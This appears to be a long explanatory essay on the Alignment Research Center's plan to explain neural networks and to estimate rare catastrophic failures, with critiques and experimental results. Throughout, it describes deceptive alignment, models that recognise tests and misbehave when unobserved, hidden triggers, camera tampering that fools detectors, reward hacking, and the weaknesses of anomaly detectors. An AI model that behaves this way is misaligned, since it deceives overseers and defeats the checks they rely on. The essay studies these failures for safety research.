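For the smallest network, ARC checked every region of the possible inputs. The 32-weight network has too many regions for checking each one to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the number of checks. The analysis was good enough for ARC to build an improved version of the network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

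The 432-weight network has 16 hidden units, and ARC worked out what five of them do. Suppose the inputs so far are 0.3, 1.2, 1.9 and 0.7. One unit holds the largest number before the latest one, which is 1.9. Another holds how much the latest number raised the maximum, which is 0. A third holds the maximum of all four numbers minus the latest, which is 1.2. The other two do the third unit's calculation, but each leaves out one earlier number. Leaving out the input 1.2 doesn't change the result, while leaving out 1.9 lowers it to 0.5. Comparisons like these are enough to solve the task, because the maximum falls only when the largest number is left out, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

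ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units and an accuracy of 99%. The trained network has only 16 hidden units. ARC described five of them approximately but couldn't calculate how much the approximations matter. The other 11 have denser connections that ARC couldn't match to anything in the handmade network. ARC could therefore describe part of the trained network's method but couldn't deduce the figure of 95.3%.

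Two readers took up the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. One described four of the units quite accurately in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The second found that the network reaches 100% accuracy when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. The second reader also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads, which lets the output weights convert an angle into a position. Someone replied asking for an estimate of the accuracy that deduced the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in experiments. The second reader came closer to this but didn't post a finished estimate.

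Gabriel Wu's estimate for the max-of-ten transformers was close even though they have thousands of weights, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Recurrent networks may be harder because they reuse their weights at every step. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because this reuse lets interesting structure arise more easily by chance.

ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the 432-weight network, or on most of the larger ones in AlgZoo. It regards the manual analysis as a warm-up, because its plan depends on an algorithm that finds explanations automatically.

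### Structure as compression

Such an algorithm needs a general way to write down whatever structure it finds. ARC's best guess is some form of compression. But Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, can be high even when the string has little structure. It is low for a million zeros and close to a million bits for a million random bits, though the only thing to say about the random string is that it's random.

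A related measure, sophistication, counts only the structure in a string and leaves out the noise. It is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of strings in which the given string is a typical member. For example, a string might consist of 500 random bits, each written twice. Its structure is the rule that every bit appears twice, which takes very few bits to specify, and its noise is the other 500 bits needed to pick it out from all the strings that follow the rule.

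Applying this to networks could let ARC reuse its work on random weights. Suppose half of the 256 units in a layer are copies of the other half, and the weights otherwise look random. The copies would make cumulant propagation inaccurate, but an explanation could include the pattern of copying. The network would then be typical of networks with that pattern, and an estimator designed for such networks could be accurate again. Winer describes the strategy as turning worst cases into average ones.

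It may also be connected to watching training. A short program that would generate the network describes how the network could have arisen, while a record of training describes how it actually arose. Winer suspects that robust explanations will need both but says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection.

This work is at an early stage. Winer writes that ARC has no catalogue of the types of structure, no good way to encode them, and no complete understanding of what an estimator should do when someone points one out. He attributes this to ARC's lack of a non-trivial example that it fully understands. The ten-weight network presumably counts as trivial, and people explained it by hand, without a general method.

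### Measuring the world, explaining the model

ARC accepts measurements of a network's inputs but not of the network itself. Winer's simplest example combines measured inputs with an analysis of the weights. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and someone has collected T of them. The usual method runs the network on all T inputs and averages the outputs. The alternative uses the inputs only to estimate the mean, then calculates the network's average output over that curve from the weights.

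If the network is a single ReLU and the true mean is 0, the expected squared error with T inputs is about 0.34/T for the usual method and 0.25/T for the alternative, so the alternative needs about a quarter fewer inputs to reach the same error. The advantage is much larger for a function that outputs 1 only when the input exceeds 3, where the alternative's squared error is about 70 times smaller. That advantage depends on the inputs following a bell curve even far from the mean, where the data contain almost no examples.

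Real inputs, such as requests to a chatbot, don't follow such a simple formula. ARC would need to assume something about their general form, for instance that a generative model of a certain depth could have produced them. Winer says that in a few months this went from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of definite technical questions, but ARC hasn't yet worked through them.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

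David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the plan. He published his objections in 2025 with ARC's support. Some ARC staff replied at the time, and Christiano replied at length in 2026.

Matolcsi thought that creating a formal language for heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and that ARC hadn't made much progress. An ARC researcher answered that a framework good enough for neural networks would already be worth having, and would probably be useful for something. The researcher agreed that even this more limited goal was daunting.

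Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network, such as "Obama" following "Barack". He noticed that ARC's hardest questions often got postponed until someone solved this one. The same ARC researcher first hoped to set the problem aside, but conceded that no realistic application could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

Christiano's reply was more definite. In 2025 ARC still expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. It should be possible, for example, to deduce how much losing its queen hurts a chess program's chances against a particular opponent, and more accurately than by playing games. Brute facts can come only from the data, and ARC prefers the simplest ones that are sufficient. "Obama"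 following "Barack" is simple enough for a tiny part of the model's weights to represent. "The model behaves well whenever we ask it to" is about as complicated as the model, so a search for simple facts should avoid it.

This is a clearer answer than ARC had in 2025, but it is untested. Christiano says that ARC could test the answer fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. The AlgZoo results show that ARC is still far from that.

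Matolcsi also doubted that a search for explanations would use its computing time on the right things. One defender of ARC compared the search to gradient descent, which also has to settle what to memorise and what to derive from general rules, and does so without anyone specifying which is which. Matolcsi replied that gradient descent only has to make the model perform well, while the search for explanations also has to uncover scheming, even if the scheming has no effect on performance and explaining it doesn't make the explanation any simpler. Christiano's plan to explain all the structure the model has learned would cover scheming, since scheming would be part of that structure. But this works only if the explanation is complete, and the one for the 432-weight network isn't.

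A model's success can depend on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or the people it talks to. ARC had held that an explanation should contain as much information about them as the model has. Matolcsi couldn't see how this fitted with the aim of explaining what really happens rather than what the model predicts will happen. Christiano answers that the explanation will include facts about the environment, for instance that a calculator gives correct results. An algorithm would learn these facts from data, with the goal of learning everything about the environment that helps predict the model's loss. That should include at least everything the model could have learned by reducing the same loss. This leaves some choice about which facts to model, and Christiano says ARC has given this question less attention than the others.

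Matolcsi also saw a problem with explanations that refer to goals. People explain why a shop's shelves are full by saying that competent employees want to keep them stocked, and an explanation of an AI system may need similar steps. But suppose the system's job is to guard a diamond, and the explanation is that a competent system wants the cameras to show one. That explanation fits equally well whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The problem gets worse if the system hires people or builds another AI to help. Christiano agreed about the case where it builds another AI. ARC's methods can't guarantee that an aligned AI will build aligned successors, and ARC would try to help AI researchers with that problem as it helps human ones. He didn't say how much an explanation of a single model may rely on goals.

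Matolcsi found the timing daunting as well. Most training compute probably still goes into predicting text, before developers train the model for particular tasks. Explain would have to start during this stage and produce an explanation rich enough to adapt to any later question. Christiano accepts this, since ARC now wants one explanation of the whole model. It is less clear what ARC would do if a company no longer trained models from scratch and only adapted one it had made years before. Matolcsi thought this could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to train a new model. If the company had kept the random seed and the data, it could perhaps repeat the original training with Explain running alongside, but it would have to pay for that training again.

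He was more positive about ARC's work on small networks with exact tasks, although he feared that it didn't address the questions that worried him most. An explanation of a single task would impress him but not change his view of the plan much. A method that worked on several different tasks would greatly surprise him and give him hope that it could go further. Christiano thinks these small networks are the right place to start, because in a purely computational setting ARC can't blame a failure on brute facts about the world.

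Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he no longer followed ARC's work closely enough to continue the discussion.

### What are the odds?

Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's ambitious plan works at about 0%, and he had the impression that people at ARC usually said 10–20%. In 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that is superhuman across the board makes ARC's work obsolete. Reaching those goals would mean finding explanations of models trained on real data, automatically and with little compute, and using them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

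The plan assumes that good explanations of trained networks exist and that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, but he gives the second less than even odds. He has some optimism about the second because mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it can find their explanations too.

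AlgZoo is weak evidence against the second bet. Training produced the 432-weight network automatically, and researchers have so far failed to explain it despite substantial effort. The evidence is weak because they worked largely by hand, while Christiano's bet is about an automatic search, which nobody has yet worked out how to set up.

He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing ways of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers very good for a project of its size. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

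### Other laboratories have changed course

The interpretability teams at two leading AI companies have moved in the opposite direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team would instead work on problems where partial understanding already helps, and measure its progress on concrete tasks.

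Their main example comes from Anthropic. Tests of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into recurring features, did no better than this simple method, despite the field's years of work on them.

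Nanda and colleagues also give technical reasons for their disappointment. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. This matters less to ARC, because its estimates come from the weights, not from such experiments. The other problem, which applies to ARC directly, is that descriptions of networks in terms of features still have large errors that show no sign of going away. ARC hopes an estimator can treat the leftover errors as random once an explanation has captured the structure in them, but the 432-weight network shows that this is hard even on a tiny scale.

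A year later Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Another is that AI systems have been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and somebody has to investigate why.

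Neither change is evidence that full explanations are impossible. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out success and that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several. Some researchers are more hopeful. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points to progress in finding simpler circuits that match a network's behaviour more faithfully. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. In one image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture made at least 99% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says it extends to most neurons in models with trillions of weights.

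If that is right, finding structure may be easier than ARC fears. But ARC also has to combine the interpretable units into a numerical estimate, and it couldn't do that in the 432-weight network even after interpreting five of the units.

Nanda and colleagues want ambitious projects judged like practical ones, by whether they produce results on a task. ARC has set such a task by challenging people to match sampling on the 432-weight network. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution.

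## Can it deal with failures too rare to sample?

ARC wants to explain trained networks mainly because of failures that testers are unlikely ever to see. In its earlier example, a failure occurs only when three independent one-in-a-million conditions are all met. ARC estimates that sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while someone who knows this structure would need about 3 million. Someone who also understood what makes each condition true might need even fewer.

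Reading the catastrophe detector might be enough to show that it requires all three conditions. Showing that the conditions are independent is harder, because that depends on what the network does with its inputs.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) contains a more extreme example. A detector flags an action only if the action is too large in 20 directions at once, and each direction depends on a feature that is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active at once is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, so such a failure is too rare to find by sampling. But about 10,000 runs would show each of the 20 features around 100 times. Each measured probability would typically be off by 10%, so their product would usually be within a factor of two of the truth.

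### Matching sampling is not enough

The matching sampling principle requires an estimate to be as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. For rare failures this is a very weak requirement. Suppose the network fails with probability p. The output of the detector is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its variance is p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p. With enough computing time for 1/ε² runs, the principle allows a squared error of ε²p, or a typical error of ε√p. The estimate can separate p from zero only if this error is smaller than p:

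ε√p < p, which means ε < √p, or 1/ε² > 1/p.

But sampling also needs about 1/p runs to see one failure. If p is one in a billion and there is time for a million runs, the principle allows an error about 32 times as large as p, so an estimator that ignored the failure and returned 0 would satisfy it.

Any advantage on rare failures must therefore come from structure in the particular network. ARC expects trained networks to have plenty of structure to exploit, but this is a hope that doesn't follow from the inequality.

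In one clear case, a heuristic method estimates rare events better than sampling does. Wu and colleagues took random networks of width 256 and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the small probability of exceeding 3. Their third-order cumulant method used about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that many runs does worse than guessing zero once the probability drops below 1 in 5,695. The cumulant method had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, around two in a million. It beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

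These networks had random weights, so the team knew in advance what kind of distribution to expect at each layer. A trained network could contain a trigger that makes the tail of its distribution behave quite differently.

### When does a small probability rule out every failure?

A low failure rate still allows some failures, but because the number of possible inputs is finite, a low enough rate would rule them out. Suppose every input has a probability of at least m. If even one input causes a failure, the failure rate is at least m. A rate below m therefore means that no input causes a failure, which turns a claim about the average into a claim about the worst case.

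For a language model, m is extremely small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (pieces of text), there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. If all are equally likely, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹. Under a more realistic distribution, the least likely input would have an even lower probability. If the distribution gives some inputs zero probability, no estimate based on it can cover them.

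This threshold applies to the true failure rate, so an estimate below it does not rule out a failing input. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a function has N equally likely inputs. There is a 50% chance that it always outputs 0 and a 50% chance that it outputs 1 on exactly one input, and nobody can feasibly tell which. The failure rate is either 0 or 1/N, so the reasonable estimate is 1/(2N). That is below the threshold of 1/N, yet there is a 50% chance that the function has a failing input.

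Multiplying a reasonable estimate by N gives the expected number of failing inputs, and the probability of at least one failure can't be higher than that number. To be 99.9% sure there are none, we would need an estimate of at most 0.001/N, or about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰² for the language model.

A heuristic explanation can't realistically support such a number, because someone may later find a relation that it missed. Suppose the calculation gives 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the explanation missed a mechanism that makes the network fail on one input in 10²⁰. That chance alone raises the estimate to about 10⁻²⁹. Getting below 10⁻⁴⁷⁰² would require more certainty that no such mechanism exists than anyone could have in an argument still open to revision. G's output doesn't account for this chance, so an output of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ wouldn't be a good reason to believe that the network never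 fails.

For worst-case claims, a proof has an advantage that better estimation is unlikely to remove. An estimated failure rate of one in a trillion is a much less demanding claim, but doubts about the explanation still matter. If you think there is a 1% chance that the explanation misses a mechanism causing one failure in a million, you should not believe any estimate below one in 100 million.

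### How accurate does the estimate have to be?

Even ordinary accuracy is sometimes impossible to achieve. Suppose a network fails whenever its input is a solution to a certain logical formula. Estimating the failure rate then means estimating how many solutions the formula has, which computer scientists widely believe is infeasible in general. The Alignment Research Center accepts this and aims for less. If the formula was chosen at random, the average for random formulas is a reasonable estimate. If training selected the formula because it has many solutions, then training used information that shows this, and an explanation built up during training could include that information.

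ARC also argues that rough estimates would be enough to detect the failures it worries about most. A catastrophic action, such as designing a doomsday device, is too complex for a network to produce by accident, so a network that produces one has probably computed that it should. ARC calls a system deceptively aligned if it is malign but pretends to be benign while people are watching. Such a system has to decide whether each situation is a test, and it will occasionally be wrong. If it mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in a trillion times, testers will almost certainly never see it happen. But if a benign system would behave the same way with probability 10⁻³⁰, we could still distinguish the two using an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a million.

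The argument depends on the detector as well as on the estimate. ARC's default idea for a detector is a weaker, trusted AI system that has more time than the model it checks, can question that model about its plans, and can run experiments. If this system wrongly flags a harmless action as harmful once in a billion times, those false alarms will hide a true failure rate of one in a trillion. If it can never recognise certain harmful actions, a deceptive model that knows this can choose one of them, and the estimated failure rate would then be low because the detector misses the harm.

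The probability of a failure also depends on the choice of inputs. In a talk on low-probability estimation, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The failure may be extremely rare on today's inputs, but it would be common in 2032. ARC has suggested adding noise to the training inputs to widen the distribution, which makes it more likely to include a trigger. At the extreme, a uniform distribution covers every possible input, though almost all of them are gibberish.

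A more practical suggestion is to study red teams, the people who search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Their procedure involves random choices, so it defines a distribution of inputs. ARC would estimate how likely the red team is to succeed, without waiting for it to do so. This would still miss a trigger that the red team has no chance of producing, such as the solution to a puzzle that a deceptive model predicts somebody will solve later. ARC hopes to handle such triggers by making the estimate account for any information the model contains about its future inputs, but has no method for this yet.

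### Modelling the network's activations

The 2024 post proposed estimating failure rates by modelling the numbers inside the network, called activations. The method joins the network and the detector into one computation. It starts with a distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of activations at each layer. The distribution at the last layer gives an estimate of the probability that the detector outputs 1.

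The simplest version uses a multidimensional bell curve at every layer, which makes it the same as covariance propagation. ARC saw a possible use for it in training. A developer could adjust the averages and covariances of the inputs to maximize the estimated failure rate, then train the network to lower that estimate, without having to find an actual input that causes a failure.

A second version describes each layer as a sum of features that switch on independently. Developers usually learn such features from sampled activations, but the samples are unlikely to include a rare catastrophe. ARC worked out how to calculate each layer's features from those of the layer before, without sampling. But the calculation rewards features that describe typical behaviour. For example, a feature that represents how lethal a plan is might be essential for estimating the risk, but the method could leave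 it out because it adds almost nothing to a description of ordinary requests. ARC didn't know what to reward instead.

ARC also described two deeper problems. One is that a method that describes one layer at a time doesn't keep track of how earlier layers produced their results, as in the earlier example of the scrambled bit that two layers both compute.

The other problem is that the activations have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a network calculates the same number twice and raises an alarm if the results differ. The alarm never sounds, but if the model of the activations gives any probability to impossible combinations, it may predict false alarms. Excluding every impossible combination doesn't work either. Each remaining combination comes from a real input, so the estimate is the exact failure rate for some distribution of inputs, and it can be above zero only if that distribution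 contains a failing input. For the function with at most one failing input, finding that input is infeasible, so the method would usually have to return 0, even though the reasonable estimate is 1/(2N).

ARC suggested keeping only summary numbers, such as averages and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution has them. Cumulant propagation works this way. The drawback is that the summary numbers can be inconsistent with each other, as in the earlier example where the estimate for the average of a square was negative.

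In mid-2024 these methods had not done better than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the rare event.

### Rare words from small language models

Later that year, ARC published a systematic comparison, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), using transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a harmless one, the output of a particular token. Each model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so the task was to estimate how often the chosen token would score highest on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, such as strings of hexadecimal digits.

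The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many runs, so the measured values for the rarest events are uncertain. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would find even a one-in-100,000 event less than once on average.

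Two of the four methods compared were forms of importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target token more likely, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times more common, each appearance of that input counts as a thousandth of a case. One form favours tokens that raise the target's score, choosing them independently at each position. It finds them using the model's gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect that score. The other form takes a random walk through possible inputs, making gradual changes and tending to keep those that raise the target's score.

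The remaining two methods extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs. The simpler one measures how far the target's score falls short of the winning score, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap would close. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each input's final activations into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. Assuming the two parts are independent, it then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another. With 65,536 inputs this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to contain events far rarer than any in the original runs.

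Both forms of importance sampling did better than QLD, which did better than the bell curve. All the comparisons used the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises severe underestimates especially heavily. So the approach closest to ARC's ideas improved on plain sampling but did worse than searching for inputs.

Search fails when nobody can find the input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one particular string is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. Treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, without finding such an input.

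ARC gives a similar example about safety, in which a model misbehaves when it sees a prime factor of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factorise when ARC wrote about it. A red team can't produce a trigger. But suppose the input is a random 1,024-bit number and each of the two factors has 1,024 bits. Anyone who understood that the model checks for these factors would know that exactly two of the 2¹⁰²⁴ inputs are triggers, and could state the exact failure rate without knowing either one. In a case this simple, a structural explanation could even settle the worst-case claim by showing that a failing input exists.

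Small language models contain few such obstacles, which probably helped importance sampling in the 2024 comparison, but a deceptive model might check its input for a trigger that its developers can't produce.

### Newer estimates, and a different ranking

The ranking changed when Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the methods on the same models, distributions and range of probabilities. They objected to how the earlier comparison handled estimates of exactly zero. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for a zero estimate, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted with the true probabilities. In practice nobody has those probabilities, since the task is to estimate them.

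Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Without the correction, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD never returned zero, but its estimates were too high, and the error grew as events became rarer.

One method estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into stages. It starts with a population of activation lists and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's output. It discards the lowest-scoring lists, replaces them with copies of the others, and randomly adjusts the copies while keeping their scores above the current cutoff. Then it raises the cutoff and repeats until the target token is the output. If half the population survives each stage, an event that takes 30 stages has a probability of about (1/2)³⁰,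 or one in a billion. To keep the activations realistic, the method favours values that are likely under a distribution fitted to activations from real inputs.

When errors in both directions counted about equally, this method did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate risks. Someone checking for catastrophic failures would probably prefer a method that overestimates risks, but a method that exaggerates every very small risk can't show that one model is much safer than another.

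The new method's estimates also varied more from token to token, and a few were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced the worst of these to the fitted distribution, whose tails didn't match those of the real activations. This mismatch is worrying because the tail determines how often the rare event happens. They had already chosen a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve. In matched tests during tuning, a bell curve typically made the loss about five times higher.

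It is doubtful whether any of this counts as mechanistic. Wu and colleagues describe the 2024 study as covering both mechanistic and non-mechanistic methods. But QLD and the staged method both start from activations on sampled inputs and assume that the rest of the distribution resembles them in some way, which Winer's rule forbids. If a hidden trigger produces activations unlike any in the sample, neither method gives a reason to expect them.

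*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a recent paper by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, estimates the probability of a different kind of rare event. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that nearly always gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method adjusts the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This needs far fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but it applies to one question at a time, so someone still has to think of the question.

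Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2025 forecasting method by Jones and colleagues. It measures how likely a model is to misbehave on each question in a small test set, then uses the statistics of extreme values to predict the worst cases in a much larger set. It therefore assumes that the test set is representative.

The models in the studies by Wu and Hilton and by Parulekar and Liu had at most four layers, and the rare event was the model producing one particular word. Nobody appears to have used an explanation of a large model's weights to estimate how often the model would cause serious harm.

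### Training against the estimate

ARC also wants to use these estimates to make failures less likely. Ordinary training adjusts a network using sampled inputs, so it can't respond to an event that never appears among them. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a billion and a loss of a billion. It adds 1 to the average loss, which may be more than everything else combined, but a million training examples have only a 0.1% chance of including it. If developers could calculate the average loss from the network's weights, training could reduce the event's probability before it ever happened.

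Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. They demonstrated it with the small network that learned to imitate a random one, but that experiment involved no rare catastrophe. They note that Fischer and colleagues had already trained small models this way in 2022, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

Training a network to lower the estimate also creates a risk. Training can lower the estimate by moving the failure into a part of the computation that the explanation misses, so an estimate that is accurate for an ordinary network may be inaccurate for one trained this way. Mike Winer of ARC therefore says that the estimator has to be robust against an adversary. The catastrophe detector has to be robust too, because a network could learn to produce harmful actions that the detector accepts.

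### Good behaviour for a different reason

In a series of posts in late 2022, ARC set out mechanistic anomaly detection, its proposed solution for when a model can fool a detector. The idea is to explain why the model's behaviour looks good in training, then flag any new input on which the behaviour looks good for a different reason.

In the example of the system that guards a diamond, the cameras show a diamond during training because there is one in the vault. If the system later puts a photograph of the diamond in front of each camera, the cameras show the same picture for a different reason. An explanation that relies on the real diamond being in the vault would account for the training data but fail on the new input, so an alarm could sound even if nobody had seen the trick before. This method works on each input as it arrives and doesn't need an estimate of how rare the trick is. It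 could therefore catch a failure that happens only once, provided it checks the input before the action takes effect.

A strict test would require every short explanation of the behaviour in training to also apply to the new input. That could cause constant false alarms. If there are 5,000 partial explanations and each fails independently on one normal input in 1,000, an average of five fail on each normal input, and fewer than 1% of normal inputs have no failures. Someone would have to decide which explanations matter and find a precise way to tell whether an explanation applies to a single input.

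In 2025 ARC described how anomaly detection could work together with low-probability estimation. Let C(M(x)) be 1 if the catastrophe detector objects to what the model M does on input x. Let A(x) be 1 if the detector doesn't object but its approval has an unusual cause. Training would then try to lower the average of

max{C(M(x)), A(x)},

while a second process searched for distributions of inputs that raise it. The model could do well only by satisfying the detector for the usual reason. For this to work, the detector would have to be good enough that the model could fool it only by deliberately working out how, since that deliberate effort is the difference in mechanism that A has to notice. ARC says that this leaves many details unexplained.

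### Testing simple anomaly detectors

No one can test this proposal directly, because no one can produce the explanations it requires. Researchers have tested simpler detectors that look for unusual activations. The most thorough test covered here is in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025).

Researchers trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to use different methods depending on a name in the prompt. The model was supposed to answer correctly if the name resembled "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule that sometimes gave the right answer if it resembled "Bob". The detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on harder questions with names they had not seen, and a detector did well if it gave the Bob-like cases higher scores.

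Most of the detectors measured how far a model's activations were from its activations on the trusted questions. Others measured how much the answer depended on particular parts of the network. The table gives AUROC for four of the ten tasks, where random guessing scores 0.5. Each average covers all the detectors tried on that task.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
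| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic. On other subjects the results were inconsistent, and most of those for Llama were close to guessing. On some tasks this may be because Llama had hardly learned the faulty rule, which leaves little to detect. But the detectors also did poorly on city populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the rule.

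Among the detectors that learned only from trusted questions, the best averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Letting a detector also see the test questions, without labels, raised the best averages to 0.94 and 0.79. A developer who can collect suspicious cases over time could reasonably use this advantage, but it isn't available for a failure that has to be caught the first time.

The detectors did about as well on questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer as on questions where it doesn't. On Mistral, the best detector given only trusted questions scored 0.86 and 0.84. This is encouraging for ARC's idea because the detector could pick up a difference in how the model reached an answer even when the answer was correct.

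But the detector may have been picking up on the name. In an earlier version of the test, every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" was missing. When Johnston and colleagues replaced these with many names, most tasks became harder, some of them much harder. This only reduces the problem, because the model still has to represent which group a name belongs to. A model that deceives its developers might not have such a clear internal label.

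The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Scores from two standard ways of measuring unusual activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so combining them would add little. A probe-based detector scored only 0.64 on Mistral, far below its score in Anthropic's experiments on models with hidden triggers.

These scores would not be good enough for very rare failures. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones, which is better than most of the averages here. If one input in a million is bad, the detector will raise about 10,000 false alarms per million inputs and at most one correct alarm. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

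The experiments leave ARC's proposal mostly untested. The detectors flag unusual activations, but an ordinary request on a new subject can also produce those. ARC wants to detect when a model behaves well for an unusual reason, which requires an explanation of the usual reason.

Winer writes that by 2026 nobody had turned the proposal into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He thinks that if it worked, it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. But he can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly put anomaly detection aside while it tries to explain why models perform well. Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. Without it, a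 low estimated failure rate would cover only the failures that the catastrophe detector can recognise.

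## Could such an estimate vouch for a committed choice?

ARC's published work is about estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. ARC has not proposed using its methods to show that an AI agent will keep a promise, and nobody else appears to have published such a proposal. The idea is an inference from ARC's work, but in theory it only requires replacing the catastrophe detector with a breach detector, a function that outputs 1 if the agent's action breaks the promise and 0 if it doesn't. The average of that function over the situations the promise covers is the probability of breach.

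Others have worked on parts of the question. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, discusses how AIs could make commitments credible by deploying subagents that must follow auditable instructions. In 2014, eight years before ARC's first paper on heuristic arguments, Christiano co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, about programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other.

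### How sure does a partner have to be?

Take the supplier who would build a production line because a manufacturer's AI agent has promised to pay even if the market collapses. Suppose relying on the promise gains the supplier g if the agent keeps it and costs l if the agent breaks it. If the probability of breach is p, relying on the promise pays on average when

(1 − p) · g ≥ p · l, which means p ≤ g/(g + l).

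With g = 1 and l = 999, the supplier can accept a breach probability of up to one in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean trials give 95% confidence that the rate is below that, provided the trials represent real collapses. A less cautious supplier, who started by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, would need only 998 clean trials to bring the expected chance of breach down to one in 1,000.

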